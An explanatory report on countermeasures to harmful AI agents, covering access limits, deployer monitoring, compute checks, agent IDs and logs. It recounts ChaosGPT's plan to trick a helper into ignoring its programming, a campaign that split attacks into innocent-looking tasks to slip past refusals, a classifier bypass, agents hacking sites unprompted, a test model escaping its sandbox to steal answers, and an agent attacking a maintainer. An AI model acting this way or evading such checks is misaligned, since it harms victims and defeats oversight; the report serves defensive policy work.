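# Countermeasures to deliberately released harmful AI agents: access limits, identification and liability

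## What a deliberately released harmful agent is, and what was first proposed

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools and services to pursue a goal with little human direction. Someone can give an agent a harmful goal and let it run. Proposed countermeasures include limiting who can run capable agents, monitoring agents while they work, tracing a harmful agent to its operator (the person or group that sets its goal and runs it), and making someone pay for the damage.

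Two papers laid out most of these proposals early. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023), written for the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, treated the deliberate release of agents as a malicious use of AI, alongside bioterrorism and propaganda. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) examined what people outside an agent's operation would need to know about it to govern it.

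### Agents and releases

Chan and colleagues treat agency as a matter of degree. A system has more agency when it needs less detailed instruction, its behaviour is more directed towards a goal, it affects the world more directly, and it can keep operating for longer. An image classifier has very little agency, while a language model that can plan and book a holiday has much more. They do not count a language model on its own as an agent. It becomes one when combined with scaffolding, which is software that adds extra prompts, a memory, planning routines and connections to tools. Some of the best-known scaffolding is free to download, so an operator can build an agent around a model whose developer did not intend that use.

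Hendrycks and colleagues sort catastrophic risks by cause into intentional, structural, accidental and internal ones. A deliberate release is an intentional risk, while a leak of a dangerous model from a company is an accidental one. Internal risks come from systems that do harm nobody asked for, and several small examples occurred in 2026. Scientific American reported that agents running on OpenAI and Anthropic models took unsanctioned actions on the open internet while working on a cybersecurity challenge in a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The New York Times counted at least four further incidents in which OpenAI's agents hacked or tried to break into websites, including government and university sites, without being told to, according to Slashdot's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Tried to Breach Government Site in May* (2026).

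Accidental and deliberate harm may look the same from outside, but the operators behave differently. Someone whose agent misbehaves unprompted usually wants to know about it and will switch it off, while someone who released a harmful agent on purpose will remove its labels, lie about who they are and restart it when it stops. A safeguard that relies on the operator's help can therefore work well against unprompted misbehavior and do nothing against deliberate release. Hendrycks and colleagues also worry about a case in between, in which people release a powerful agent with no harmful instruction, and think that this too could end in mass destruction.

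### ChaosGPT

The standard example of a deliberate release dates from April 2023. On 30 March that year, the game developer Toran Bruce Richards had published AutoGPT, a free scaffolding program. The user enters a name, a role and up to five goals, which the program passes to one of OpenAI's language models. The model returns reasoning, a plan, a criticism of the plan and a next action. AutoGPT carries out the action, feeds the result back to the model and repeats the process.

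About a week later a user posted a video of a modified copy called ChaosGPT. The user had given it the role of a "destructive, power-hungry, manipulative AI" and five goals: destroy humanity, establish global dominance, cause chaos and destruction, control people through manipulation, and attain immortality. It could browse the web, read and save files, run code and talk to other agents, according to The Decoder's *ChaosGPT is the first public attempt to destroy humanity with AI*. The user also switched on "continuous mode", in which the loop runs until the program reaches its goal.

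ChaosGPT then mostly searched the web. According to Vice's *Someone Asked an Autonomous AI to ‘Destroy Humanity’* (2023), it googled the most destructive weapons, found a news article about the Tsar Bomba (a Soviet nuclear device from 1961) and planned a tweet about it to attract like-minded followers. It then started a helper agent on the model GPT-3.5 to do more weapons research, but the helper replied that it was focused on peace. ChaosGPT generated a plan to deceive the helper and tell it to ignore its programming. When the plan failed, ChaosGPT went back to Google. Its only effect on the world was two tweets, posted to an account with 19 followers, one of which described humans as "among the most destructive and selfish creatures in existence". The Decoder adds that ChaosGPT's plan for manipulating the public included a condition that it stay within the law.

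Accounts differ on how ChaosGPT was set up. Hendrycks and colleagues write that the project bypassed the safety filters, and they date it to one month after the release of GPT-4, which seems to imply that it used GPT-4. *Identifying and Mitigating the Security Risks of Generative AI* (Barrett, Boyd and colleagues, 2024), the report of a workshop at Google, describes a "jailbroken" version. The Decoder reports that it ran on GPT-3.5 through OpenAI's official interface for programmers. Neither news account describes the user bypassing any safeguards; the user typed in the goals and the model accepted them. If The Decoder is right about the model, GPT-3.5 refused to research weapons as the helper but agreed to do so as ChaosGPT, which suggests that refusals are an unreliable defence. All the accounts agree that the model was OpenAI's, and by The Decoder's account it ran at OpenAI, while the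 scaffolding handled the agent's other functions.

ChaosGPT failed because it was bad at its task. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #2*, it had neither "the intelligence" nor "the means" to operate dangerous weapons. AutoGPT agents of the time struggled to plan ahead and repeated their own mistakes. Hendrycks and colleagues add that ChaosGPT could not hack computers, or survive and spread. These were limits of 2023 software rather than deliberate safeguards.

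Some of those limits no longer apply. In late June 2026 an attacker used an AI agent to run a ransomware operation, which the security company Sysdig assesses as the first documented extortion driven end to end by a language model. The attacker, whom Sysdig calls JadePuffer, got in through a flaw in an internet-facing copy of Langflow, a tool for building AI applications, then moved on to the intended victim and attacked its production database. CyberScoop reports that the operation included reconnaissance, theft of credentials, movement between connected systems, encryption, destruction and a ransom note, but that the agent did not carry out every step, so "end to end" slightly overstates its role. At the Black Hat security conference that summer, Michael Dalton of OpenAI said that fully automated attacks "are real now" and that attackers would soon deploy groups of agents on purpose (Cyber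 Magazine, 2026).

### Why one person could be enough

Hendrycks and colleagues open their chapter on malicious use with Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult whose members released poison gas in the Tokyo subway in March 1995 to bring about the end of the world. The attack killed 13 people and seriously injured 5,800. People with such aims exist in every period, but the tools available to them change, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect AI to make both ordinary and powerful people capable of more destruction.

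When many people have a dangerous capability, the outcome depends on the least careful or most malicious of them. The Center for AI Safety calls this the "unilateralist's curse", because once agents can do severe harm, it takes only one person to ask for it. Suppose n people can run a sufficiently dangerous agent, and each has an independent chance p of releasing one in a given year. The chance of at least one release that year is then 1 − (1 − p)^n, which is about 63 percent for a million people with a one-in-a-million chance each. Limiting access lowers n, and the prospect of being caught or having to pay damages lowers p, though only among people who care about either.

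Hendrycks and colleagues name several groups that might release a harmful agent. As evidence that some people want to cause harm, they cite an estimate that sociopaths and psychopaths make up around 3 percent of the population, and point to mass shooters and bombers with no earlier record of violence. Workers who lose their livelihoods to automation might retaliate. Ideology could move others. Hendrycks and colleagues quote the computer scientist Richard Sutton, who holds that "succession to AI is inevitable", and report that Google's co-founder Larry Page regards AIs as humanity's rightful heirs. People who have grown attached to chatbots may also demand autonomy for them.

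This is thin evidence about p. The 3 percent figure counts people with a personality disorder, hardly any of whom try to kill large numbers of strangers, and believing that machines will one day succeed us is quite different from releasing a harmful agent to speed that up. The list also omits money, which was the motive behind JadePuffer. Including it makes the argument stronger as applied to ordinary crime but weaker as applied to catastrophe, because an extortionist needs victims who can still pay.

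A bigger gap concerns what happens after the release. The paper argues that a single attack with an engineered pathogen could be enough because a virus can spread around the world before anyone mounts a defence, but it gives no comparable reason for agents. The catastrophic version of the argument depends on whether a harmful agent could keep going while banks, cloud companies and security teams, many with capable AI of their own, tried to shut it down. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), which restates the case, is pessimistic about this. In its scenario, an unleashed agent hacks humanoid robots, makes biological weapons and uses the robots to spread them, after which there may be "no wrestling back control". Every step would have to succeed against people trying to stop it. The modest version of the argument requires only that one person with a capable agent can do serious damage to somebody,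 as JadePuffer already has.

### The first proposals

Hendrycks and colleagues close the chapter with four suggestions:

1. Biosecurity: closer scrutiny of AI systems with biological capabilities and tighter access to them, together with general measures such as testing wastewater for pathogens.
2. Restricted access to dangerous systems: for instance, offering them only through cloud services, after a know-your-customer check (verifying who a customer is before giving access), and requiring developers to show minimal risk of catastrophe before they publish a model for anyone to download.
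3. Research on anomaly detection, meaning software that spots unusual behaviour on the internet or in other systems, and that still works when attackers try to evade it.
4. Legal liability for the developers of general-purpose AI, possibly strict liability, a duty to pay for harm whether or not the developer was careless.

The first proposal concerns pathogens and would affect an agent only if its operator wanted a biological weapon. The other three apply to agents directly, though the authors wrote them for malicious use in general and give each no more than a paragraph. The same chapter warns that governments might respond to these threats with intense surveillance and keep AI in the hands of a trusted few, which could lead to entrenched totalitarian rule. The authors want monitoring kept to the lowest level that makes the risks negligible.

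Nothing on that list would let a bank know that the customer moving money is software, or let the police know whose software it is. To address this lack of information, Chan and colleagues assess three ways to gain visibility, which they define as information about where, why, how and by whom AI agents are used. An agent identifier marks an agent's outputs to show that an agent is acting, or which one. Real-time monitoring checks an agent's activity as it happens, so that someone can flag or block it. An activity log records an agent's inputs and outputs, which investigators can use after the event.

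Malicious use is only one of the five risks that motivated the proposal. The others are overreliance on agents, harms that build up slowly and unnoticed, interactions among many agents, and agents that start further agents. For most of these risks, the operator has no reason to resist the proposed measures, and their design reflects this. The paper does say that when malicious users cause harm, enforcers will need ways to identify them and hold them accountable.

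*Visibility into AI Agents* called for more work on the measures' feasibility and side effects rather than immediate adoption. A record of what someone's agent does is close to a record of what that person does, and governments or companies could abuse it. The paper suggested voluntary standards as one way to gain experience, but acknowledged that these might reveal nothing about malicious use. In a blog post summarising the paper under the same title, lead author Alan Chan added that information reduces risks only if somebody acts on it, and that delay could be harmful because AI is moving fast.

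### Who stands between the operator and the harm

Every countermeasure needs someone to carry it out, and that someone has to be in a position to see or stop the agent. Chan and colleagues distinguish five parties, though they say "user" for the operator. One company can be several of them at once. Here they are with ChaosGPT as the example, taking The Decoder's account of how it ran:

| Party | Role | In the ChaosGPT case | What it can see |
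|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Builds the model or other parts of the agent | OpenAI for the model, Richards for AutoGPT | Nothing, once others run its work without it |
| Deployer | Runs a model or agent and serves it to others | OpenAI | In principle, everything that goes into and comes out of the model |
| Compute provider | Supplies the hardware | Whoever supplied the servers for OpenAI's model | How much computing a customer uses, and perhaps what for |
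| Service provider | Runs a tool or platform that the agent uses | Google, Twitter | Only the requests that reach its own service |
| Operator | Sets the goal and runs the agent | The user who posted the video | Whatever the operator cares to look at |

The deployer has by far the best view of what an agent is doing, but an operator can run an agent without a deployer. In a hosted agent, the deployer runs the model. ChaosGPT was hosted even if its scaffolding ran on the user's computer, because every step of its reasoning passed through OpenAI, which could have read the goals, blocked the requests or closed the account. In a self-run agent, the operator runs the model on owned or rented hardware. This requires an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, or a stolen copy of a closed model.

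Chan and colleagues say that malicious actors could run an agent themselves to escape detection. They also mention an intermediate arrangement, in which the operator assembles an agent from several deployers' systems and each deployer handles a part too minor to attract attention. The operator of a self-run agent is responsible for attaching the identifier, monitoring the agent and keeping the logs, and Chan notes that self-monitoring does not prevent intentional misuse.

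One possible reply in 2024 was that deployers probably handled a substantial share of all agent activity, because the most capable models were available only through them and using a deployer is more convenient than running a model oneself. Convenience matters little to an operator with something to hide, so for such operators the reply depends on how far hosted models are ahead of downloadable ones. An operator who accepts a less capable model and runs it on rented hardware still has a compute provider, which may notice a very large operation. If the operator owns the hardware, only the service providers remain in the chain, and each sees only the part of the agent's activity that involves its own service.

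## Limiting who can run a capable agent, and stopping hosted ones

The leading American companies still do not let anyone download their best models, so an operator who wants to use one has to go through a deployer. The deployer can refuse the operator access at the start or cut the agent off while it runs.

### Getting access to a model

Deployers now practise several versions of what Hendrycks and colleagues call structured access: use only through a cloud service, with limits and customer checks.

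The strictest way to limit access is to offer a model only to invited organisations. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, but did not release it to the public. According to Fortune (2026), the company worried that the model would make large AI-driven cyberattacks more likely that year. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists launch partners including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, along with more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They were to use the model to find and repair flaws before attackers did. Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners* reports that about 150 more organisations later received invitations. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* is more sceptical, comparing the mix of safety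 warnings and withheld access to OpenAI's promotion of GPT-2 in 2019.

Such a list keeps out anonymous operators with harmful goals, although a dishonest employee at one of the roughly 200 organisations on it could still misuse the model. It also keeps out nearly everyone with a good use for the model. Anthropic therefore released one underlying model in two forms in June 2026. Selected Glasswing partners got Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, and the public got Claude Fable 5, which has much stronger ones.

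OpenAI lets customers it has vetted do more security work than ordinary customers. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) explains that this is because someone who plans to repair vulnerabilities and someone who plans to exploit them can make the same request to find them. Individuals must pass a government ID check. According to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*, they have also had to log in with a hardware-backed passkey since 1 September 2026, which makes stolen accounts harder to use. Organisations must describe the defensive work they plan and may not pass the access on to their own customers. Anthropic has similar checks for a few uses. According to its *Identity verification on Claude*, individuals must provide a passport or other physical photo ID and sometimes a live selfie, and organisations must also provide a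 registration number.

A check like this establishes who someone is but provides little evidence of what they intend to do. A person with no criminal record passes it, and Hendrycks and colleagues' own examples of likely attackers include people with no history of violence. The check does make a ban harder to evade, because the operator needs a new identity as well as a new email address, and it makes some people hesitate.

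Coverage is also patchy. On 12 June 2026, three days after the release of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US government placed export controls on both models, which required Anthropic to block access by foreign nationals. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for all users. Fable 5 became available again on 1 July.

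### Monitoring by the deployer

Once an operator has an account, the deployer can monitor what the agent does. Chan and colleagues expect software to do most of this monitoring, since agents act too fast and in too many places for people to follow. It works best for clear violations, such as an agent using a tool outside its permissions, leaking sensitive information or exceeding a usage cap. It can also flag anomalies and signs that an agent is gaining unusual influence, such as very large transactions, heavy use of computing power or many sub-agents (agents that it starts). Some problems appear only when the deployer combines information about several agents. For example, thousands of agents moving money quickly between accounts at the same time could bring down a system, even though one agent doing so may be harmless.

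The deployer can then pause the flagged activity until the user explicitly approves it, much as a bank suspends an account when it suspects fraud. This works well when an agent has strayed from its instructions. But a user who wants the agent to cause harm will approve the activity, so in a deliberate release the deployer has to judge for itself whether the activity is harmful and close the account if it is.

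Detecting harmful agents is hard because nearly all activity is harmless. Suppose that 10 agents in a million are harmful, and that a monitor flags 99 percent of harmful agents and 1 percent of harmless ones. It will flag about 10,000 agents, of which about 10 are harmful. A deployer that bans everyone it flags will lose customers, and one that sends every flagged case to a human will need many reviewers. Attackers will also try to look ordinary, which is why Hendrycks and colleagues call for research on anomaly detection.

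Anthropic screens every request to Fable 5 with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems. According to Anthropic, they look for offensive hacking, such as building malware, and for a large share of biology questions that could serve either medicine or weapons. A flagged request usually goes to a weaker model. Anthropic deliberately set the classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, with a larger "safety margin" than in any earlier launch. It says the alternative to such a broad biology classifier was to hold the model back until the safeguards were more precise.

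The margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's safeguards. Many jailbreaks unlock only one narrow behaviour, and with a wide margin it is likely to be something harmless that the classifier was blocking out of caution. The worst kind is a universal jailbreak, which unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. Nobody had found one for Fable 5 by the end of June, though Anthropic thinks that probably no model can be made immune.

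The bypass that led to the June suspension was narrow. Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. Anthropic found that every other model it tried could write the same demonstration. It trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99 percent of cases but also interrupts ordinary coding and debugging more often. The safeguards also hindered independent testing. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that several organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some of their test prompts or passed them to the weaker model.

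Real-time monitoring doesn't require the deployer to keep a record. Chan and colleagues compare it to a filter in a messaging app, which can delete a harmful message without storing the conversation. This matters to businesses with trade secrets, and by 2024 some cloud companies were promising them that they would monitor for abuse without keeping logs. Anthropic monitors Fable 5 and also requires every user to let it keep prompts and outputs for 30 days. A filter that stores nothing would miss an attack split across requests that each look innocent.

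### The Claude Code espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected an attack of that kind, in which a group was using its programming agent, Claude Code, to break into other organisations' computers. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which the company calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

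People chose the targets. Software the group had built then divided each attack into small technical jobs, such as scanning a network or testing a password, and gave them to many instances of Claude. The operators posed as employees of security firms doing defensive tests. Each job looked legitimate by itself, and Claude carried them out despite its training to avoid harm. Anthropic estimates that AI did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. People stepped in at a few points, such as to approve the move from reconnaissance to attack or decide which data to steal. In one sequence the company describes, Claude spent 2 to 6 hours extracting and sorting the contents of a database, and the human operator spent 5 to 20 minutes reviewing the results.

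Anthropic eventually detected the attack because it was sustained. At its peak, the operation made several requests a second, far more than a person could type. Over the next ten days, the company worked out the extent of the operation, banned accounts as it found them, and notified victims and the authorities. By then the group had broken into a handful of its targets and taken credentials and internal data. It had probably also handed other teams lasting access to those networks, which banning its accounts would not remove.

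Monitoring cut this campaign short after it had already succeeded in places. Anthropic gives no starting date, so it is unclear how long the group worked undetected. Claude's mistakes also slowed the attackers, because it sometimes reported credentials that did not work or presented public information as a discovery, and people had to check its results. A more reliable agent would get further before a monitor that depends on sustained activity caught it. Anthropic responded by improving its classifiers and building prototypes for earlier detection. There is plenty to detect, since the online catalogue Malpedia lists Anthropic's misuse report of September 2026 under 37 labels of the same type as GTG-1002.

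### Checks on rented computing power

Someone who runs an open-weight model has no deployer to screen requests, but may still rent computing power from a provider. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed that the US government make cloud companies check their largest AI customers as banks check theirs. A customer would provide proof of incorporation, the names of its directors, and the identity of anyone who controls the company or owns at least a quarter of it. The provider would verify these against government registries, ask what the computing power was for, watch for use that did not match the stated purpose, and report high-risk customers. It could cut off a customer at any time, whereas nobody can recall an exported chip. Egan and Heim also considered an AI system that tries to rent computers to copy itself,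 and wanted providers to confirm that every customer is a genuine legal entity.

Their scheme is for companies that train frontier models. They suggested starting at the amount of computation used to train GPT-4, which only a handful of models had reached in 2023, and they left the running of finished models out of scope. A single agent falls below any such threshold by an enormous margin. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word), so a model with 70 billion parameters needs about 1.4 × 10^11 operations per token. An agent that uses a million tokens a day performs 1.4 × 10^17 operations a day. A common legal threshold for training is 10^26 operations, and the agent would reach it after

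10^26 / (1.4 × 10^17) ≈ 7 × 10^8 days,

or roughly two million years.

Two million such agents would together reach the threshold in one year. Compute providers can detect a deployment that large, which is the kind Chan and colleagues have in mind. A provider that notices a very large deployment and can tell that it consists of agents could ask the customer to prove that identifiers, monitoring or logs are in place. Lowering the threshold enough to catch a single agent would mean investigating practically every small business that rents a server. Egan and Heim rejected a threshold that covers every AI model because it would produce too much information to be useful.

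An operator could also split a large deployment between providers. When American banks had to report daily transactions above $10,000, some customers spread their deposits over several days and accounts. Egan and Heim expect customers to do the same with computing power and suggest that providers share information to catch them, although US antitrust law may limit what competitors can tell each other. Providers also find it hard to know what a customer is doing. Some sell "confidential" computing, which is designed to prevent the provider from seeing the customer's data.

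Egan and Heim found in 2023 that US cloud companies did not have to verify customers before giving them access to advanced AI chips. The customer checks in the two US rules of 2026 are part of export control. A rule in force since January allows case-by-case licences for selling chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China. The law firm Baker McKenzie lists know-your-customer and remote-access safeguards among the conditions. Exporters must also give the government a list of intended remote users in China, Russia, Iran and five other places, according to PolicyRisk.

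The second rule took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS (2026), the export-control bureau of the US Commerce Department, says the aim is to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around limits on physical shipments. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go into a data centre that supplies "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Computing power is significant if its total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it handles, is above 12,000,000. The January rule's limit for a single chip is 21,000, according to the Compute Law Blog, so the November threshold equals about 570 chips at that limit.

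Both rules target states and large firms, and they affect a lone operator indirectly at most. Neither requires an American cloud company to identify an American customer who rents a few chips. If Chinese developers get less computing power, though, they may be slower to improve the open-weight models they publish, which are among those a lone operator would download.

### Open-weight models

Open-weight models are the main gap in all these controls, since an operator with suitable hardware can run one without a deployer or a compute provider. Hendrycks and colleagues want developers to pass a minimal-risk test before publishing a model, which would be demanding because publication is irreversible. Anthropic could fix the Fable 5 bypass in under three weeks because every request passed through its own systems, but a developer cannot repair copies that other people have saved. Chan and colleagues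 point out that tests before release do not account for what users do afterwards, such as training the model further or connecting it to new tools. If Anthropic had published the weights of Fable 5, operators could have run the model without its classifiers, which are separate systems, and had something close to Mythos 5.

Capable open-weight models already exist. Anthropic found that Kimi K2.7, from a series of open-weight models by the Chinese company Moonshot, could also reproduce the results of the Amazon bypass. OpenAI wrote in February 2026 that many models with strong hacking skills, including open-weight ones, would soon be widely available. Restricting a hosted model therefore mostly delays misuse until a downloadable model catches up. The delay helps when defenders can use it to repair software flaws, as Glasswing's partners do. It helps less against fraud, because people's susceptibility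 to deception can't be fixed the way software can.

There are still serious arguments for open release. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that publishing a model for biological research could speed up the work and save lives, though they warn that someone might use it to develop weapons. Outsiders can test an open-weight model without a company rerouting their prompts. Its users also don't need a deployer or government to keep allowing them access. In June 2026, a single order cut off all Fable 5 users for almost three weeks, which nobody could have done if the model had been running on the users' own machines.

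Defenders of open release can also argue that one more model adds little risk if a comparable one is already available. Anthropic reasoned similarly about the Amazon bypass, and its proposed scale for rating jailbreaks includes how far they take an attacker beyond existing tools. The argument is sound for any single release, but using it repeatedly allows risk to rise steadily, because each new model becomes the baseline for the next. It also doesn't justify being the first to publish a dangerous capability, which is where a minimal-risk test would do the most good. Getting every capable developer in every country to accept the test would be difficult, since the unilateralist's curse applies to developers as much as to operators.

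### Concentration of power

The controls also give a few companies and governments a great deal of power. A handful of firms dominate cloud computing, and Chan and colleagues warn that monitoring their customers would amount to monitoring much of society. A cloud provider may be able to infer sensitive facts from how a customer uses its machines, even without opening the customer's files, and deployers see more than cloud providers do. Thieves could steal this information from a provider with poor security.

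Restricted access favours the companies that receive it. Amazon, Google and Microsoft were among the first to get Mythos Preview, and all three rent out computing power. Hendrycks and colleagues worry about corporations that use powerful AI to manipulate customers and escape political control, and about governments that use it to watch a whole population without the cooperation of many officials. Such a regime might also outlast its founder, since a leader's death can create an opening for reform but AI systems do not die.

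They reply that both dangers are real, so access to AI and governments' surveillance powers each need limits. Ideally, systems with extremely dangerous capabilities would either not exist or belong to a democratically accountable body, under strong checks and balances, and nobody could use monitoring tools to suppress dissent. They don't say who would decide how much monitoring is enough. That decision is difficult because the least intrusive controls are also the weakest against a single agent. Egan and Heim's scheme relies largely on the chip-hours that cloud companies already count for billing, which reveal little about a customer and can't be used to identify one agent. Classifiers have a better chance of finding it, but only by screening everyone's requests.

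Chan and colleagues propose more specific limits. They would collect more data only where an agent's work is riskier, and give regulators summary statistics where those are enough. Investigators who want records that identify a user would have to show a compelling need, possibly to an independent adjudicator. Users could place their data with a trust that decides on their behalf who may see it, and companies could publish the requests they receive from governments.

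## Identifying an agent and tracing it to its operator

When access limits and monitoring fail to stop a harmful agent, somebody has to find out who is running it. A bank or telephone company that dealt with the agent usually can't tell which deployer runs the model or who set its goal.

### Agent identifiers and agent cards

An agent identifier would supply some of this information along with the agent's outputs. Chan and colleagues describe three choices that its designers face:

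- Which outputs carry it. A picture could carry a watermark, and a request to a bank's software could carry an extra line of text. Designers might insist on an identifier only for outputs that matter, such as purchases or requests for a lot of computing power.
- Who can see it. For a payment, that could be the bank, the other party or whoever runs the bank's software interface. Other agents might need to see it too.
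- How specific it is. A mark showing that some agent is involved is enough for a law that requires bots to disclose themselves. An investigator needs an identifier that points to one particular agent.

The identifier could also link to an "agent card", which might cover the underlying model (test results, earlier incidents), the particular agent (tools, permissions, goals) and the people and companies behind it. If an agent's transactions carry an identifier, a regulator who hears that the agent is running a financial scam can look up the card, find the deployer and ask it to investigate or shut the agent down.

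A deployer can reliably fill in some parts of the card, such as which model it is running and for which account, but it has to take the user's word for the agent's goal. The group behind the Claude Code espionage campaign claimed to be doing defensive tests, and an honest deployer might have copied that claim onto the card.

### Making an ID hard to fake

Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *IDs for AI Systems*, work out what a trustworthy ID would require. They would give one to each "instance" of an AI system, which is roughly one user's chat session, much as every aircraft has its own tail number. Two sessions with the same model can behave very differently, because the users gave different instructions or because an attacker hijacked one of them. The paper considers three ways to abuse an ID:

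- Tampering: an attacker changes the ID on its way to the recipient. The encryption that already protects most internet traffic prevents this.
- Forgery: an attacker writes an ID and pretends that a deployer issued it. Deployers can sign their IDs digitally, so that anyone can check where an ID came from.
- Using a real ID for another agent: an attacker copies a genuine ID and attaches it to an agent of their own. Deployers can bind each ID cryptographically to the outputs of the agent it belongs to. A standard called C2PA already does something similar to record the origin of images and other content.

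These defences show who issued an ID and which agent it belongs to, but the recipient still has to trust the issuer. An operator who runs the model can issue an ID containing false information and sign it correctly.

In one of the paper's examples, an operator tells an agent to carry out a telephone scam. The agent starts several sub-agents, perhaps with different deployers, and they place calls through a telephone company. The company receives each sub-agent's ID and stores it with the record of the call. The ID names the deployer and links to the original agent's ID. When victims complain, the company passes the records to the police. The police contact the deployers, with a warrant if they need one to see the logs, and follow the links from the sub-agents to the original agent and its user.

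The police might be able to do this without IDs, by asking internet providers to trace the sub-agents' network addresses. On a conservative view, IDs would only save time in this case, but that is still useful if one operator can start hundreds of callers. The links between IDs are a weak point, because a deployer cannot always detect when an operator's own software combines agents from several places.

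### Service providers as enforcers

A scammer will not volunteer an ID, and can choose a deployer that doesn't issue them. The proposed solution is for services to require one. A bank could turn away agents that lack an ID from a deployer it trusts, and a telephone company could ask for an ID before connecting any calls. Governments could require the most consequential services to do this.

*IDs for AI Systems* recommends that service providers begin by limiting how many requests an agent without an ID can make, rather than refusing to serve it. They would do this first for large payments and for services that contact people, where a harmful agent can do a lot of damage. The paper's precedent is HTTPS, the secure form of web connection, which became normal without central enforcement, partly because browsers warned users about sites that lacked it.

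Agents can get around such a rule by passing as human. An agent can click through a bank's website as a customer would, instead of using the bank's interface for software. CAPTCHAs, the tests that websites use to tell people from software, are becoming less reliable as AI improves. A bank could demand proof of human identity for risky transactions, but the agent might present forged or stolen documents. Chan and colleagues expected many users to prefer the software interfaces anyway because they are more convenient. That is plausible for honest users, but a scammer will accept some inconvenience to avoid identification.

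An operator can also borrow an ID, or have someone with a valid one buy something for them, as adults buy alcohol for minors. Stolen IDs are worse because they lead investigators to an innocent person, who may lack the expertise to show that the system failed. For this reason, *IDs for AI Systems* advises against treating an ID as conclusive evidence.

Strict enforcement would also shut out honest people who run their own agents. They would have to switch to an approved deployer, even if it logged too much or its agents worked badly in their language. Both papers suggest borrowing from Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that automatically issues free HTTPS certificates to websites. A similar service could give IDs to self-run agents, but if it gave them to everyone who asked, scammers would get them too. An ID can only be traced to a person if somebody has checked who that person is, and checking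 brings back much of the cost and intrusion that the free service was supposed to avoid.

### ID schemes in 2026

Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, reviewed existing standards in April and found none that covers the whole life of an agent's identity. The most mature standards let a program prove which program it is. The least developed part is delegation, where one agent passes its authority to another, which passes it to a third. No deployed standard lets the recipient of a request verify such a chain back to a person, which the scam-call example relies on.

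In the United States, the standards agency NIST had by then published a concept paper on agent identity with five areas of focus but no guidance on implementation. The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had launched an initiative on agent standards in February. No federal law covered AI identity. Businesses often fail to tell even their own agents apart. According to figures cited by Otsuka and colleagues, only 21.9 percent of organisations give agents their own identity, while the rest use shared keys or people's credentials.

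China has built a national system for registering AI agents to verified people. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) describes the design and gives the third quarter of 2026 as the planned public launch. The system's architect and staff of the institutions that operate it helped write the paper. A person first proves their identity to a service of the Ministry of Public Security, in a process that includes a face check. The ministry then sends a reference number, but no name, to the State Information Center, a separate government body, which links the number to every agent the person registers. An agent can then prove to a shop or bank that it is registered to a verified person without revealing who that person is, and the shop or bank keeps the proof.

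To trace the agent, a legal authority must get the reference number from the Center and then have the ministry match it to a name, because neither body can identify anyone on its own.

Registration is voluntary under current law, so the system pressures a hostile operator only to the extent that service providers demand the proof. The operator could also pay or coerce someone else to register, and a correct trace would then lead to that person instead. One face check lets a stand-in register any number of agents, and He and colleagues expect a black market in verified identities, like those that other real-name schemes have produced.

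### Activity logs and split evidence

Without an ID, investigators depend on activity logs. A deployer's log can connect an action to the instructions that led to it, while a service provider's log better shows the action's effects. Chan and colleagues want some logs kept long after the agent is gone, because harm may surface late and an operator can start a new agent with the old one's memory. But Google kept logs for only 72 hours under one 2023 offer to business customers, so the logs would have been gone if a victim noticed a fraud after a week.

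Even complete logs are hard to use when different parties hold them. The victim knows what the agent did and when, but not which deployer ran the model. The deployer has a record of the session and the account behind it, but doesn't know which of a huge number of sessions to look at.

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, published its *Security incident disclosure* on 16 July 2026. It describes an intrusion that an autonomous agent system carried out from end to end, gaining access to some internal datasets and credentials. At the time, Hugging Face did not know which model the agent used. Five days later, OpenAI announced that the agent was its own.

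*OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (Willison, 2026) describes an accidental release. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of an unreleased model with its safeguards switched off, and the model broke out of its test environment and into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test. OpenAI maintains in its technical report that the safeguards on its public products would have detected the behaviour as unsafe.

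*Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) points out that Hugging Face had no standard way to trace the attack traffic to OpenAI. OpenAI had separately noticed something odd in its test, and the two companies identified the source only when they connected their investigations. A customer who had released the agent on purpose would have had good reason not to come forward.

In a smaller case in February 2026, Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain the Python plotting library Matplotlib, rejected a code change from an agent called MJ Rathbun, which then published a 1,100-word attack on him. *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, in The Shamblog, describes how Shambaugh, working alone, reconstructed the agent's working hours from public data on the code-hosting site GitHub. It had been active for 59 hours without a break and had published the attack 8 hours in. This was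 good evidence that software was doing the work, but it didn't show who owned the software. Shambaugh called for rules on identifying agents and tracing their owners.

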